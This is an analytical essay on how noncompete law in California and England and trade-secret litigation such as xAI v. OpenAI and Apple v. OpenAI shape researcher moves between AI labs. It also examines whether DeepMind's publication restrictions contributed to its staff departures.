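Better evidence comes from a 2008 study of Wall Street stock analysts by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda. They studied star analysts, whose performance investors rank every year. Those who changed firms did worse immediately, and on average the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for analysts who moved alone or went to a weaker firm. Those who took colleagues with them, or joined a firm with better resources, showed no significant decline.

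Analysts depend on clients and company contacts as well as knowledge, so the comparison with AI researchers is loose. But it suggests that labs should worry less about losing one famous researcher than about losing several people from the same project together to a lab with more chips. Meta's recruits from the o1 team nearly fit that description.

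## Noncompetes and trade secrets in California and London

Labs with headquarters in California, including Meta and those in San Francisco, can't enforce a contract that forbids employees to leave for a rival, even when several people from one project leave together. In London, where Google DeepMind is based, a court will enforce a noncompete that it finds reasonable.

### California's ban

California adopted its ban on noncompetes in 1872 as part of the state's first Civil Code, which borrowed heavily from a code that the lawyer David Dudley Field had drafted for New York. Since 1941 the ban has been section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code. Under it, any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business is "to that extent void".

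The main exceptions are for owners. Someone who sells a business may promise the buyer not to compete with it, and partners may make similar promises when one of them leaves. A lab that buys a start-up can therefore bind the founders who sell it, but it probably can't rely on this exception if it hires the founders and only licenses their technology.

Some federal courts used to read California law as allowing noncompetes that closed off only a small part of the market. The California Supreme Court rejected this reading in 2008, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in the accounting firm's Los Angeles office, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he wouldn't do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, though he could work for anyone else. The court still held the clause void, because the legislature could have made an exception for narrow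 restraints but hadn't.

Two laws that took effect on 1 January 2024 strengthened the ban. One wrote the *Edwards* decision into section 16600, which now voids an employee's noncompete "no matter how narrowly tailored" (quoted in Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The other, SB 699, applies the ban "regardless of where and when the contract was signed" (Bloomberg Law, *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings*, 2025). Employees can now sue employers who break the ban, and employers had to tell their staff that existing noncompetes were void (Mondaq, *File First, Pay Later*).

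SB 699 is weaker than it sounds, because many contracts specify which state's law governs them. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, worked in New York under a contract governed by Massachusetts law. In the days before he resigned to join a California competitor, he reportedly leased an apartment in California, bought a car and registered to vote there. A federal court in Massachusetts enforced his noncompete, and an appeals court upheld the ruling.

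Two other courts reached similar results in 2024. A federal court in Georgia applied Georgia law to a woman who had moved to California and kept working for the same employer from there. A federal court in California ruled against a consultant who lived in Nevada and had a contract under Maryland law, although he had clients in California and access to an office there, Bloomberg Law reported.

These rulings mostly affect people who want to move to California from elsewhere. The ban is much more secure for researchers who already live and work there, because under a separate state law from 2017 they can usually cancel a clause that puts their contract under another state's law, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it.

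Since 1 January 2026, California has also generally barred new employment contracts from making workers pay a penalty or repay a debt to their employer because they leave, although Chambers notes exceptions. Labs can still use bonuses and stock that vests over several years to reward people for staying.

### What an employer can still do

Employers in California can require staff to keep information confidential and can sue if someone takes a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and a similar state law prohibit improperly acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. A former employee doesn't violate either law just by still knowing one.

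Courts in some other states go further under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar someone from a job that would unavoidably use a former employer's secrets. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, a 1995 federal appeals court decision. William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks and bottled teas, had accepted a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. The court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for several months, although there was no evidence that he had taken any documents.

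California's Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at Schlage, had moved to a competing lockmaker, Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court reasoned that an order based on inevitable disclosure would restrict his employment as well as his use of secrets, according to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name*. Such an order would have given Schlage a noncompete after the fact, without Whyte's agreement or any payment to him.

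The argument for inevitable disclosure is stronger for AI researchers than for most employees. Someone who has watched an approach fail at one lab can't forget it when choosing experiments at another. In *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), a company that made equipment for testing chips hired a clinical psychologist, who testified that a former vice-president "cannot do anything but use" its information in his new job. IPWatchdog reports that the judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant. The psychologist may have been right about memory, but the same reasoning could bar almost any experienced employee from similar work.

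This makes it hard to separate a secret that someone remembers from the skill they have gained. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California court ruled for Apple, which had hired a start-up's staff. It held that suing people for using their own knowledge at a new employer would amount to imposing a noncompete on them retroactively. But a formula is still a trade secret if someone memorises it. In practice, a lab is more likely to win a claim over something it can state exactly, such as a reward formula, than over a researcher's sense of which ideas will work at scale.

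Negative results can be trade secrets too. The official commentary on the model law that most US states have adopted gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process won't work. But a lab would have to show that a rival used this knowledge, and the only evidence might be that the rival didn't run a particular experiment.

A company that sues under California law must also identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand documents from the other side. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* that this requirement doesn't apply to claims under the federal act. The company still has to identify the secret precisely by trial, but it can begin collecting evidence with a less detailed description. Chambers sees this as an advantage of suing under federal law. It should appeal to an AI lab, which would rather not spell out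 its best methods at the start of a lawsuit against a competitor.

Suing on suspicion alone can be expensive. FLIR Systems, which makes thermal cameras, sued two former officers who planned a competing company but had no money, staff or product. The court ordered FLIR to pay them about $1.6 million in legal fees. SASCO, an electrical contractor, lost a bid to a company that had hired some of its staff. SASCO accused them of taking secrets without doing any forensic investigation, and had to pay about $485,000.

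### xAI v. OpenAI

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. In August, xAI sued one of them, Xuechen Li, and claimed that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok. Li has denied wrongdoing, Reuters reported. A judge barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its confidential material, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

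xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September. It accused Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. The accusations against the others were much weaker. According to *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, some had allegedly kept work chats on their devices, while two had "simply left xAI for OpenAI", in the judge's words.

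To connect OpenAI with the alleged theft, xAI said that employees had downloaded files while negotiating with OpenAI and had exchanged messages with the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. xAI also claimed that the recruiter had sent a cloud storage link to collect stolen code. OpenAI replied with screenshots showing that the link led to a packet about employee benefits, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI fires back*. In its *Answer and Affirmative Defenses*, OpenAI said that people had left because of Musk's management style, the working hours and doubts about xAI's future. Its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on inevitable disclosure, which California doesn't recognise.

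Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but let xAI file an amended one. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but it hadn't claimed that OpenAI received the files, put them into its systems or made job offers depend on them.

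Fraiture's case was harder for OpenAI because he did start work there. xAI said he had taken the code about a month before he joined, but OpenAI noted that, even by xAI's account, he had deleted it before he started. Lin held that possessing the code and taking a similar job weren't enough to infer that he had used it at OpenAI. Otherwise, she reasoned, a company could be liable whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their last employer.

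Li never started at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that he had used anything there. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that the restraining order xAI won against Li weakened its case against OpenAI, though she thinks xAI probably had to seek it anyway. A lab in this position has to choose between stopping a possible leak early and waiting for better evidence, and it will usually care more about protecting the secret than about winning the lawsuit.

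xAI asked for six more months to look for evidence, but Lin refused because it should have investigated before it sued. Its new complaint, filed in March, depended on the presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in the techniques Li understood, and wanted the methods behind Grok 4 because its next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning.

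On 15 June 2026 Lin permanently dismissed the case for two reasons, according to Mondaq. The first was that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. xAI claimed that Li had shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential". But OpenAI's engineers could have thought that the word referred to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment private. Even if they understood that the slide contained xAI's confidential information, they might have thought it was sensitive but not a trade secret. Since an innocent explanation was equally plausible, xAI needed facts that counted against that explanation, and it didn't have any.

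The second reason could affect many more interviews. Lin held that even if Li had revealed a trade secret, OpenAI had only listened, and acquiring a secret, in the legal sense, takes some active effort. A candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets may be liable, but the company doesn't become liable just because its staff heard them.

OpenAI then asked for about $1.04 million in legal fees. Lin refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, weren't "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). xAI had given notice in July of an appeal against the dismissal (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). Other judges don't have to follow Lin's decision, but a ruling by the appeals court would bind federal courts across California.

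### What an interviewer can ask

By Lin's reasoning, an interviewer can ask what a candidate has worked on, which part of it was theirs and what they found difficult. The interviewer can also set a new problem and ask how the candidate would approach it. The answers will often reveal something about the candidate's employer, since a researcher who spent a year training a model to write code can hardly describe that work without hinting at how the lab did it.

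A question such as "What exact reward did xAI use for programming problems?" is riskier. It asks for specific information that an employer would obviously want to keep secret, and the interviewer could no longer claim to have only listened. Asking for slides, code or files would be riskier still. Tishler lists evidence that could have helped xAI, including a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material and a job offer that depended on the candidate bringing it.

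A company can also be liable for using a secret that it heard without asking for it, if it knows or should know that the candidate had no right to reveal it. But a former employer would struggle to prove this. A company will probably hear about it if a competitor starts calling its customers from a stolen list, but a stolen training method is harder to notice because outsiders see only the finished model, not how its developer trained it. The signs Tishler suggests looking for, a sudden jump in ability or a revealing patent, are not good evidence in AI, because models improve suddenly for many reasons and labs often find similar methods independently.

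The law therefore gives a lab fairly little protection against what a candidate says in an interview. Candidates still have reason to be careful, because their former employer can sue them personally, and a large company can afford a lawsuit more easily than most researchers.

### When there are copied files

California courts are much tougher when someone has copied files. In *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials* (2023), an engineer had emailed himself confidential documents before leaving for a competitor and made false statements about it in two exit interviews. Seventeen departing employees had also wiped their company phones. The Court of Appeal upheld an order against both the engineer and his new employer.

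In *Applied Medical v. Jarrells* (2024), a departing employee put documents in a folder called "Good Stuff", copied it to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. A jury found him and the new employer liable. The appeals court upheld a permanent order against them even though Applied Medical hadn't proved any financial loss, IPWatchdog reports.

The largest case of this kind in AI involved self-driving cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he founded a start-up that Uber bought. Waymo had records of the downloads and a supplier's email, apparently sent to it by mistake, showing a circuit board for Uber that looked like Waymo's own. Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

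Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, is closer to these cases than to xAI's. Besides the alleged downloads and the requests for "actual parts", Apple claims that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who now runs OpenAI's hardware work, used Apple's internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products. Apple also says he and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document on security checks for departing employees. According to Mondaq, Apple uses this document to argue that OpenAI knew what its recruits had promised to keep confidential, which xAI couldn't show.

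Apple also claims that OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to use a secret metal-finishing technique by suggesting that Apple had approved it. A supplier can testify about what a customer asked it to do, but an AI lab that copied a training method would not need an outside supplier, so a wronged competitor would have no such witness.

OpenAI denies the allegations. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it published messages in which Apple employees asked Chang Liu, the engineer accused of the downloads, to help them find files after he had left. It also said that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The messages partly support OpenAI's claim that Apple managed access badly when people left, but they don't explain why Liu would download dozens of files for himself, if he did.

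MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* reports Apple's claim that more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of people from one company is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those people took documents and OpenAI is using them.

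Apple asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information before the trial. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one. OpenAI then voluntarily agreed not to use the information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Davila can enforce the agreement, which also requires OpenAI to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. He wasn't willing to give Apple everything, and called its proposal to inspect every device and file store that held its secrets a "huge ask". Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that, in a separate order, a federal judge in California told OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken".

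The agreement gave Apple most of what it wanted for the time being, within about three months of filing. It doesn't establish that OpenAI stole anything or stop any former Apple employee from working there.

OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It accused a former employee, who had come from Apple and returned there after six months, of sending himself documents about a prototype and presenting OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff. Apple had said in October that it found no evidence for this claim. OpenAI is also challenging a clause that stops people who leave Apple from recruiting their former colleagues for a year, according to Arab News' *OpenAI countersues Apple in row over trade secrets, suppliers*. A California appeals court struck down a similar clause in 2018, in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare*, though the employees in that case were professional recruiters. If OpenAI wins this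 point, one person who leaves a company will be able to bring the rest of the team more easily.

### London

Under English law, a contract restricting someone's work is void by default. Unlike in California, though, an employer can enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets or customer relationships, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Wanting to avoid competition isn't a legitimate interest by itself. Courts consider the length of the ban, the kinds of work it covers and the employee's seniority.

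English courts will sometimes remove the excessive part of a noncompete and enforce the rest. Mary-Caroline Tillman, who worked for the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, had agreed that for six months after leaving she wouldn't be "engaged or concerned or interested" in a competing business. The word "interested" made this too broad, because it barred her from owning even a few shares in a competitor. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court removed the words "or interested" and upheld the rest, whereas California's section 16600 would have voided the whole restriction.

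DeepMind reportedly uses noncompetes of six to twelve months, especially for people who work on Gemini. Some senior researchers face a year of paid garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), which draws on Business Insider's reporting. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their contracts. Microsoft was a rival employer, so he stood to gain if they could leave sooner. Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes "selectively".

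Garden leave and a noncompete can keep someone away from a rival for the same length of time. During garden leave, the person remains a salaried employee, but the company gives them no work and usually cuts off their access to its systems. A noncompete normally begins when the job ends, and English law doesn't require the employer to pay the person during it. Many contracts subtract time spent on garden leave from the noncompete. A court is more likely to accept a long restriction if the person is paid throughout.

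A researcher who resigns from OpenAI in San Francisco may be able to start at Anthropic the following week, while one with the strictest DeepMind contract has to wait a year. DeepMind can still recruit from the Californian labs without waiting. This gives it an advantage, since it can learn from its recruits sooner than its rivals can learn from the people who leave it.

It's unclear how often DeepMind enforces these terms against its best-known staff. When John Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was joining Anthropic, he said he would first take "some time to recharge", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. That could mean a holiday or a contractual wait. DeepMind and Anthropic confirmed the move, but neither mentioned a noncompete in the comments reported by Roy, Love and Metz in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind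 for Anthropic*.

TechRepublic reports that some DeepMind researchers have considered moving to California to escape their contracts. The DraftKings case suggests that a last-minute move might not work. A researcher who signed their contract and worked in London would have few earlier ties to California, and an English court would probably apply English law. Someone who transferred to Google's California offices and worked there for a few years would have a much better case.

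Britain may limit noncompetes. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed a maximum of three months, but it lost power without passing a law. The Labour government published a working paper in November 2025 that considered a time limit, a complete ban and a ban for people below a certain salary, and took comments until February 2026. Any of these changes would need legislation, so courts will keep applying the reasonableness test until Parliament acts. A ban limited to lower-paid workers wouldn't help frontier researchers. A three-month limit would, but the 2023 plan wouldn't have changed notice periods or garden leave, so DeepMind could have kept researchers from joining competitors for longer by continuing to pay them.

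### Whether the ban helps knowledge spread

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that section 16600 helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's lead mainly to its culture, in which engineers changed jobs more freely than they did in Massachusetts. Gilson thought California's law had made that culture possible. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes, so an engineer who joined a competitor there risked a lawsuit.

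Gilson also explained why companies wouldn't give up noncompetes by themselves. Each company gains when its rivals' employees are free to leave, but wants to keep its own. If companies can choose, they will all use noncompetes, even if they would all be better off without them. California removed the choice in 1872, for reasons that had nothing to do with technology. But Gilson's evidence was a comparison of two regions that also differed in many other ways.

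*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested part of his argument by using a monthly government survey to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers between 1994 and 2001. On average, 1.95% of the sample did so each month. Living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the average. Over a year, that would raise the share of people changing jobs from about 21% to 28%.

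Other computer clusters in California had job-change rates similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that something about the state, and not just the Valley's culture, was the cause. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, although section 16600 covers them too. The ban may lead to frequent moves only in industries where employers and workers already want them. AI is probably one of these, given what labs pay for each other's staff.

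Michigan provides a better test because in 1985 it repealed its 1905 ban on noncompetes, apparently by accident, as part of a broader reform of competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in other states that didn't enforce noncompetes, before and after the repeal. Inventors in Michigan became 8.1% less likely to change jobs relative to those in the other states. The effect was stronger for people who specialised in a narrow field, as many frontier researchers do.

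Hawaii went in the other direction and banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that these workers then changed jobs about 11% more often and that pay for new recruits rose by about 4%. The two states' results are close in size, and both are much smaller than the gap that Fallick and colleagues found in Silicon Valley. Much of that gap is therefore probably due to something other than the law, such as the number of rival employers within driving distance.

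All three studies measure how often people change jobs, but knowledge could spread faster without increasing innovation if companies responded by doing less research. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) covers every change in state law on noncompetes between 1991 and 2014. After an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement, patenting fell by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. People in innovative industries also changed jobs less and started fewer companies.

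Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation here, because companies that can stop staff from leaving with a secret have less need to patent it. Patents could therefore fall even if inventions didn't. Johnson and colleagues examined the quality of the patents and concluded that the loss of innovation was real. Their result is evidence against the usual defence of noncompetes, that companies invest more in research when employees can't take it to a competitor.

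The law professors Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman made that defence in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), before Johnson and colleagues published their results. They disputed Gilson's history, arguing that Boston's computer companies depended on minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers, and that this would have hurt the region under any employment law. They also argued that the legal difference between the two states was smaller than it looked, because Massachusetts courts enforced only noncompetes that they found reasonable, and California employers could get a similar effect from trade secret lawsuits and delayed pay.

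Barnett and Sichelman also argued that the statistical studies, including the one on Michigan, don't prove that noncompetes reduce mobility or innovation. Patent data show a move only if the inventor patents something both before and after it, so they miss many moves and misdate others. Michigan's economy also depended on the car industry, which was changing quickly in the 1980s. Marx and colleagues tried to adjust for this, but no adjustment is perfect. The Hawaii result makes the Michigan finding more credible because it comes from a different industry, a different decade and a legal change in the opposite direction.

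Together, these studies make it likely that the ban increases movement between companies, though perhaps only by about a tenth. None of them measured how long a technical method takes to get from one company to another, and none covers frontier labs. For those labs, the number of moves may matter less than their timing. Suppose 100 researchers a year want to leave a London lab for its rivals. If noncompetes deter 8% of them, as in Michigan, and make the rest wait six months, they prevent 8 moves and delay 92. A six-month delay would barely show up in patent data, because inventors often go years between patents.

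DeepMind's noncompetes protect its current methods better than its tacit knowledge. After a year away, a researcher's memory of a particular training recipe may be out of date, and rivals may have found the same method themselves. The researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running will probably last longer.

Noncompetes may also push people to leave Britain. In *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that after Michigan began to enforce noncompetes, more of its inventors moved to states that didn't enforce them. The effect was stronger among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more influence.

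## Does secrecy cost a lab its researchers?

Californian labs can't stop their researchers from joining a rival, and DeepMind's contracts can only delay them. Labs therefore have to give people reasons to stay, and secrecy may take one of those reasons away. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers value being able to publish.
2. A secretive lab doesn't let them.
3. Other employers do.
4. A secretive lab therefore loses researchers.

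The biologists Stern studied accepted lower pay from employers that let them publish, which is good evidence that many researchers value publishing. But a lab can be secretive about some subjects and open about others, and the employers that allow the most publishing, such as universities, tend to have the fewest chips. Researchers who would like to publish may care more about pay, computing power or their project. Researchers' recent departures from DeepMind show how hard it is to separate these motives.

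### DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind used to brag that no one ever left, according to Fortune (2026). By the summer of 2026, it was hiring only about two people for each one who left. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Fortune that this ratio fell at the same time as publication rules tightened. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. They are inferring this from the timing, because their data show where people work but not why they left.

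A former researcher told the Financial Times in 2025, "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher." According to ITdaily's summary of the newspaper's report, limits on publishing were the direct reason some people left. The summary doesn't give a number, and people who resent a rule are more likely than others to talk to a reporter about it.

The best account comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems. In March 2025, a month before the Financial Times report, he announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years at Google. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to force his papers through regardless of the rules. He thought research on security flaws should be open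 by default, and that scientists should write papers without promotional language or legalistic hedging. He said DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs.

Carlini had also considered a university job and starting a nonprofit, where he could presumably have published whatever he liked. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence how frontier models are designed before they are released. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could easily leave after a few months if the job went badly.

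Carlini didn't mind that Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its models. He wrote that the company treats safety as research, which it publishes, but doesn't treat training the best models that way. He admitted that he had received assurances that other recruits might not get. So publication rules can drive a researcher out, but Carlini cared about the rules for his own field, and he moved to a lab that is just as secretive about training.

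### Other reasons people left DeepMind

In 2026, most of the staff who explained the departures to reporters mainly cited reasons other than publishing. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, falling morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public.

Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) described engineers worn out by constant pressure to catch up, including one who had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that some people at Google blamed those delays partly on low morale, so the delays and low morale probably made each other worse. Google replied that staff often move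 between technology companies, and pointed to researchers who had said publicly that they were excited about their work.

Researchers who leave often cite a lack of computing power. In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at DeepMind, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor competing models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough chips for it at Google, so he left and founded a company called Elorian. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, 2026) that one large training run in 2024 had led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up on their work as a result.

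Anna Goldie, another DeepMind researcher, said the lab offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million. She says she now has about as much computing power as Google had offered. No report describes DeepMind offering anyone an exemption from its publication rules.

The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* adds, citing CNBC, that researchers resent seeing Google sell its chips to Anthropic while they wait for their own. Google's most damaging loss of the year, Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI, also came shortly after a dispute over computing power. The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Google had moved resources from his project to a team in London not long before he announced the move. Google's official reason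 for shifting the resources was better coordination between its teams.

OpenAI has lost people in the same way. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led its work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after the company repeatedly refused his requests for more computing power. He wanted to work on models that keep learning after training, while OpenAI's chief scientist preferred its existing approach, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said basic research still used most of the company's computing power. Nothing in the report suggests that secrecy contributed to Tworek's departure.

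DeepMind's work has also changed. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Most of the researchers on the original AlphaFold 2 paper got new assignments in the year to July 2026, some of them on Gemini. A scientist who moves from protein research to Gemini loses both the choice of subject and much of the freedom to publish. If that scientist then resigns, it is hard to tell which loss mattered more. Competition with OpenAI caused both the shift to products and the tighter publication rules, so people may partly blame the rules for departures that product work alone would have caused.

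Some researchers left over military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June 2026 because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October for similar reasons, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori then revealed that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and dozens of DeepMind staff in Britain joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google told staff that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left, and removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires, but didn't change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The clause banned criticism, not publishing methods, and neither Kirsch nor Liguori gave it as the reason for resigning.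 But the reaction to it suggests that staff accept secrecy more readily when it protects a training recipe than when it protects the company from embarrassment.

### When the decline began

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left. The Financial Times reported the six-month publication embargo almost two years later. If the ratio of hires to departures was already falling by then, the embargo can't have started the decline.

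But Google had begun to restrict publishing earlier. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside Google, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which reproduces a Washington Post report. Researchers would be able to publish only after Google had used their findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Dean then ran Google's own AI research, including the Google Brain laboratory, and DeepMind was still separate. When Google merged the two that April, the Brain researchers, including Carlini, had already worked under the stricter policy for two months.

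Secrecy may therefore have contributed to the departures, but their timing fits other causes too. ChatGPT's release, the merger, the start of work on Gemini and a boom in funding for AI start-ups all came within about a year. Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, found that 16 former DeepMind staff had started companies in the previous 12 months, compared with seven the year before. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years at the lab, said that the focus on products had lowered morale among people doing basic research. Another scientist left because he doubted that his project would survive. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French company Mistral AI, said DeepMind was "not innovative enough". None of the people Smith quoted complained about publication rules.

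Zeki's starting figure of 12 arrivals at DeepMind for each departure may also be too high. It comes from the quarter in which DeepMind merged with Google Brain. If Zeki counted Google Brain's staff as new arrivals, the ratio later fell partly because that one-off transfer had ended.

Noncompetes make the other end of the period hard to date, because they delay researchers' next jobs. The Insider reports that John Jumper, who announced his move to Anthropic in June 2026, won't start there before 2027 because of noncompetes. A researcher who resigned over the 2025 rules might likewise not have appeared at a new employer until 2026. The two published ratios, from 2023 and 2026, can't show whether departures rose after the embargo. Quarterly figures for the whole period might, but only if they used resignation dates.

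### Where they went

According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three labs also guard their training methods, and Meta added its own review of research papers during that year or shortly before it. Since 60% went to these labs, most of the people who left can't have been looking mainly for an employer that would let them publish how it trains its best models.

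Some researchers may have wanted only the freedom to publish safety research. Safety researchers at Anthropic can publish more than the company's silence about training suggests, and Carlini expected to do so. Zeki's published figures don't show how many of the 25% work on safety.

DeepMind's rules could also have pushed people towards labs that are no more open. Suppose a researcher earns w₀ at DeepMind and could earn w₁ at a rival. The freedom to publish everything is worth v a year to them, and they may publish a share p₀ of their work at DeepMind and p₁ at the rival. If nothing else differs, they will move when

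(w₁ − w₀) + v(p₁ − p₀) > 0

Suppose a researcher earns $1 million at DeepMind, has an offer of $1.1 million from a rival, and values full freedom to publish at $200,000. The rival would let them publish a fifth of their work. If DeepMind lets them publish all of it, they stay, because by moving they would gain $100,000 in pay but lose freedom they value at $160,000. If DeepMind also limits them to a fifth, they leave for the higher pay. DeepMind's restriction therefore causes them to leave, even though the rival offers no more freedom.

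DeepMind's openness used to make up for lower pay, so tighter secrecy rules would make it easier for rivals to outbid it. But the rules would make little difference to a researcher offered several million dollars.

The other 40% of leavers are harder to interpret. Hurd told Nolan that many more people than usual were starting companies, often with friends from the lab. Founders can set their own publication rules, so some of them may have wanted more openness. Zeki also names Mistral and Anthropic as the two companies that gained most from DeepMind's declining share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mistral has released the weights of many of its models, but Anthropic has never released Claude's. Researchers in the region who left DeepMind, or chose not to join it, evidently went to employers with opposite policies.

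### LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun at first looks like a clear case of a scientist leaving over publishing. He joined Facebook on condition that his lab's research would be open, and Meta's extra review of the lab's papers made him consider resigning. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

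LeCun had other reasons to leave, though. He has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they predict text and don't understand the physical world, and Meta was spending billions on them. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Meta had also made Alexandr Wang, then 28, technically his boss. LeCun later said Wang was inexperienced and had no background in research. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he said, according to The Decoder. That complaint was about who directed the research, and he could have made it even if Meta had published every paper.

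Meta planned to become a partner of LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, so he hadn't broken with Meta entirely. AMI Labs builds models that learn from video and other data about the physical world, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes its approach as open source. That gives him both the openness and the research programme he wanted. He would probably still have left if Meta had dropped the extra review but kept Wang in charge and language models as the priority.

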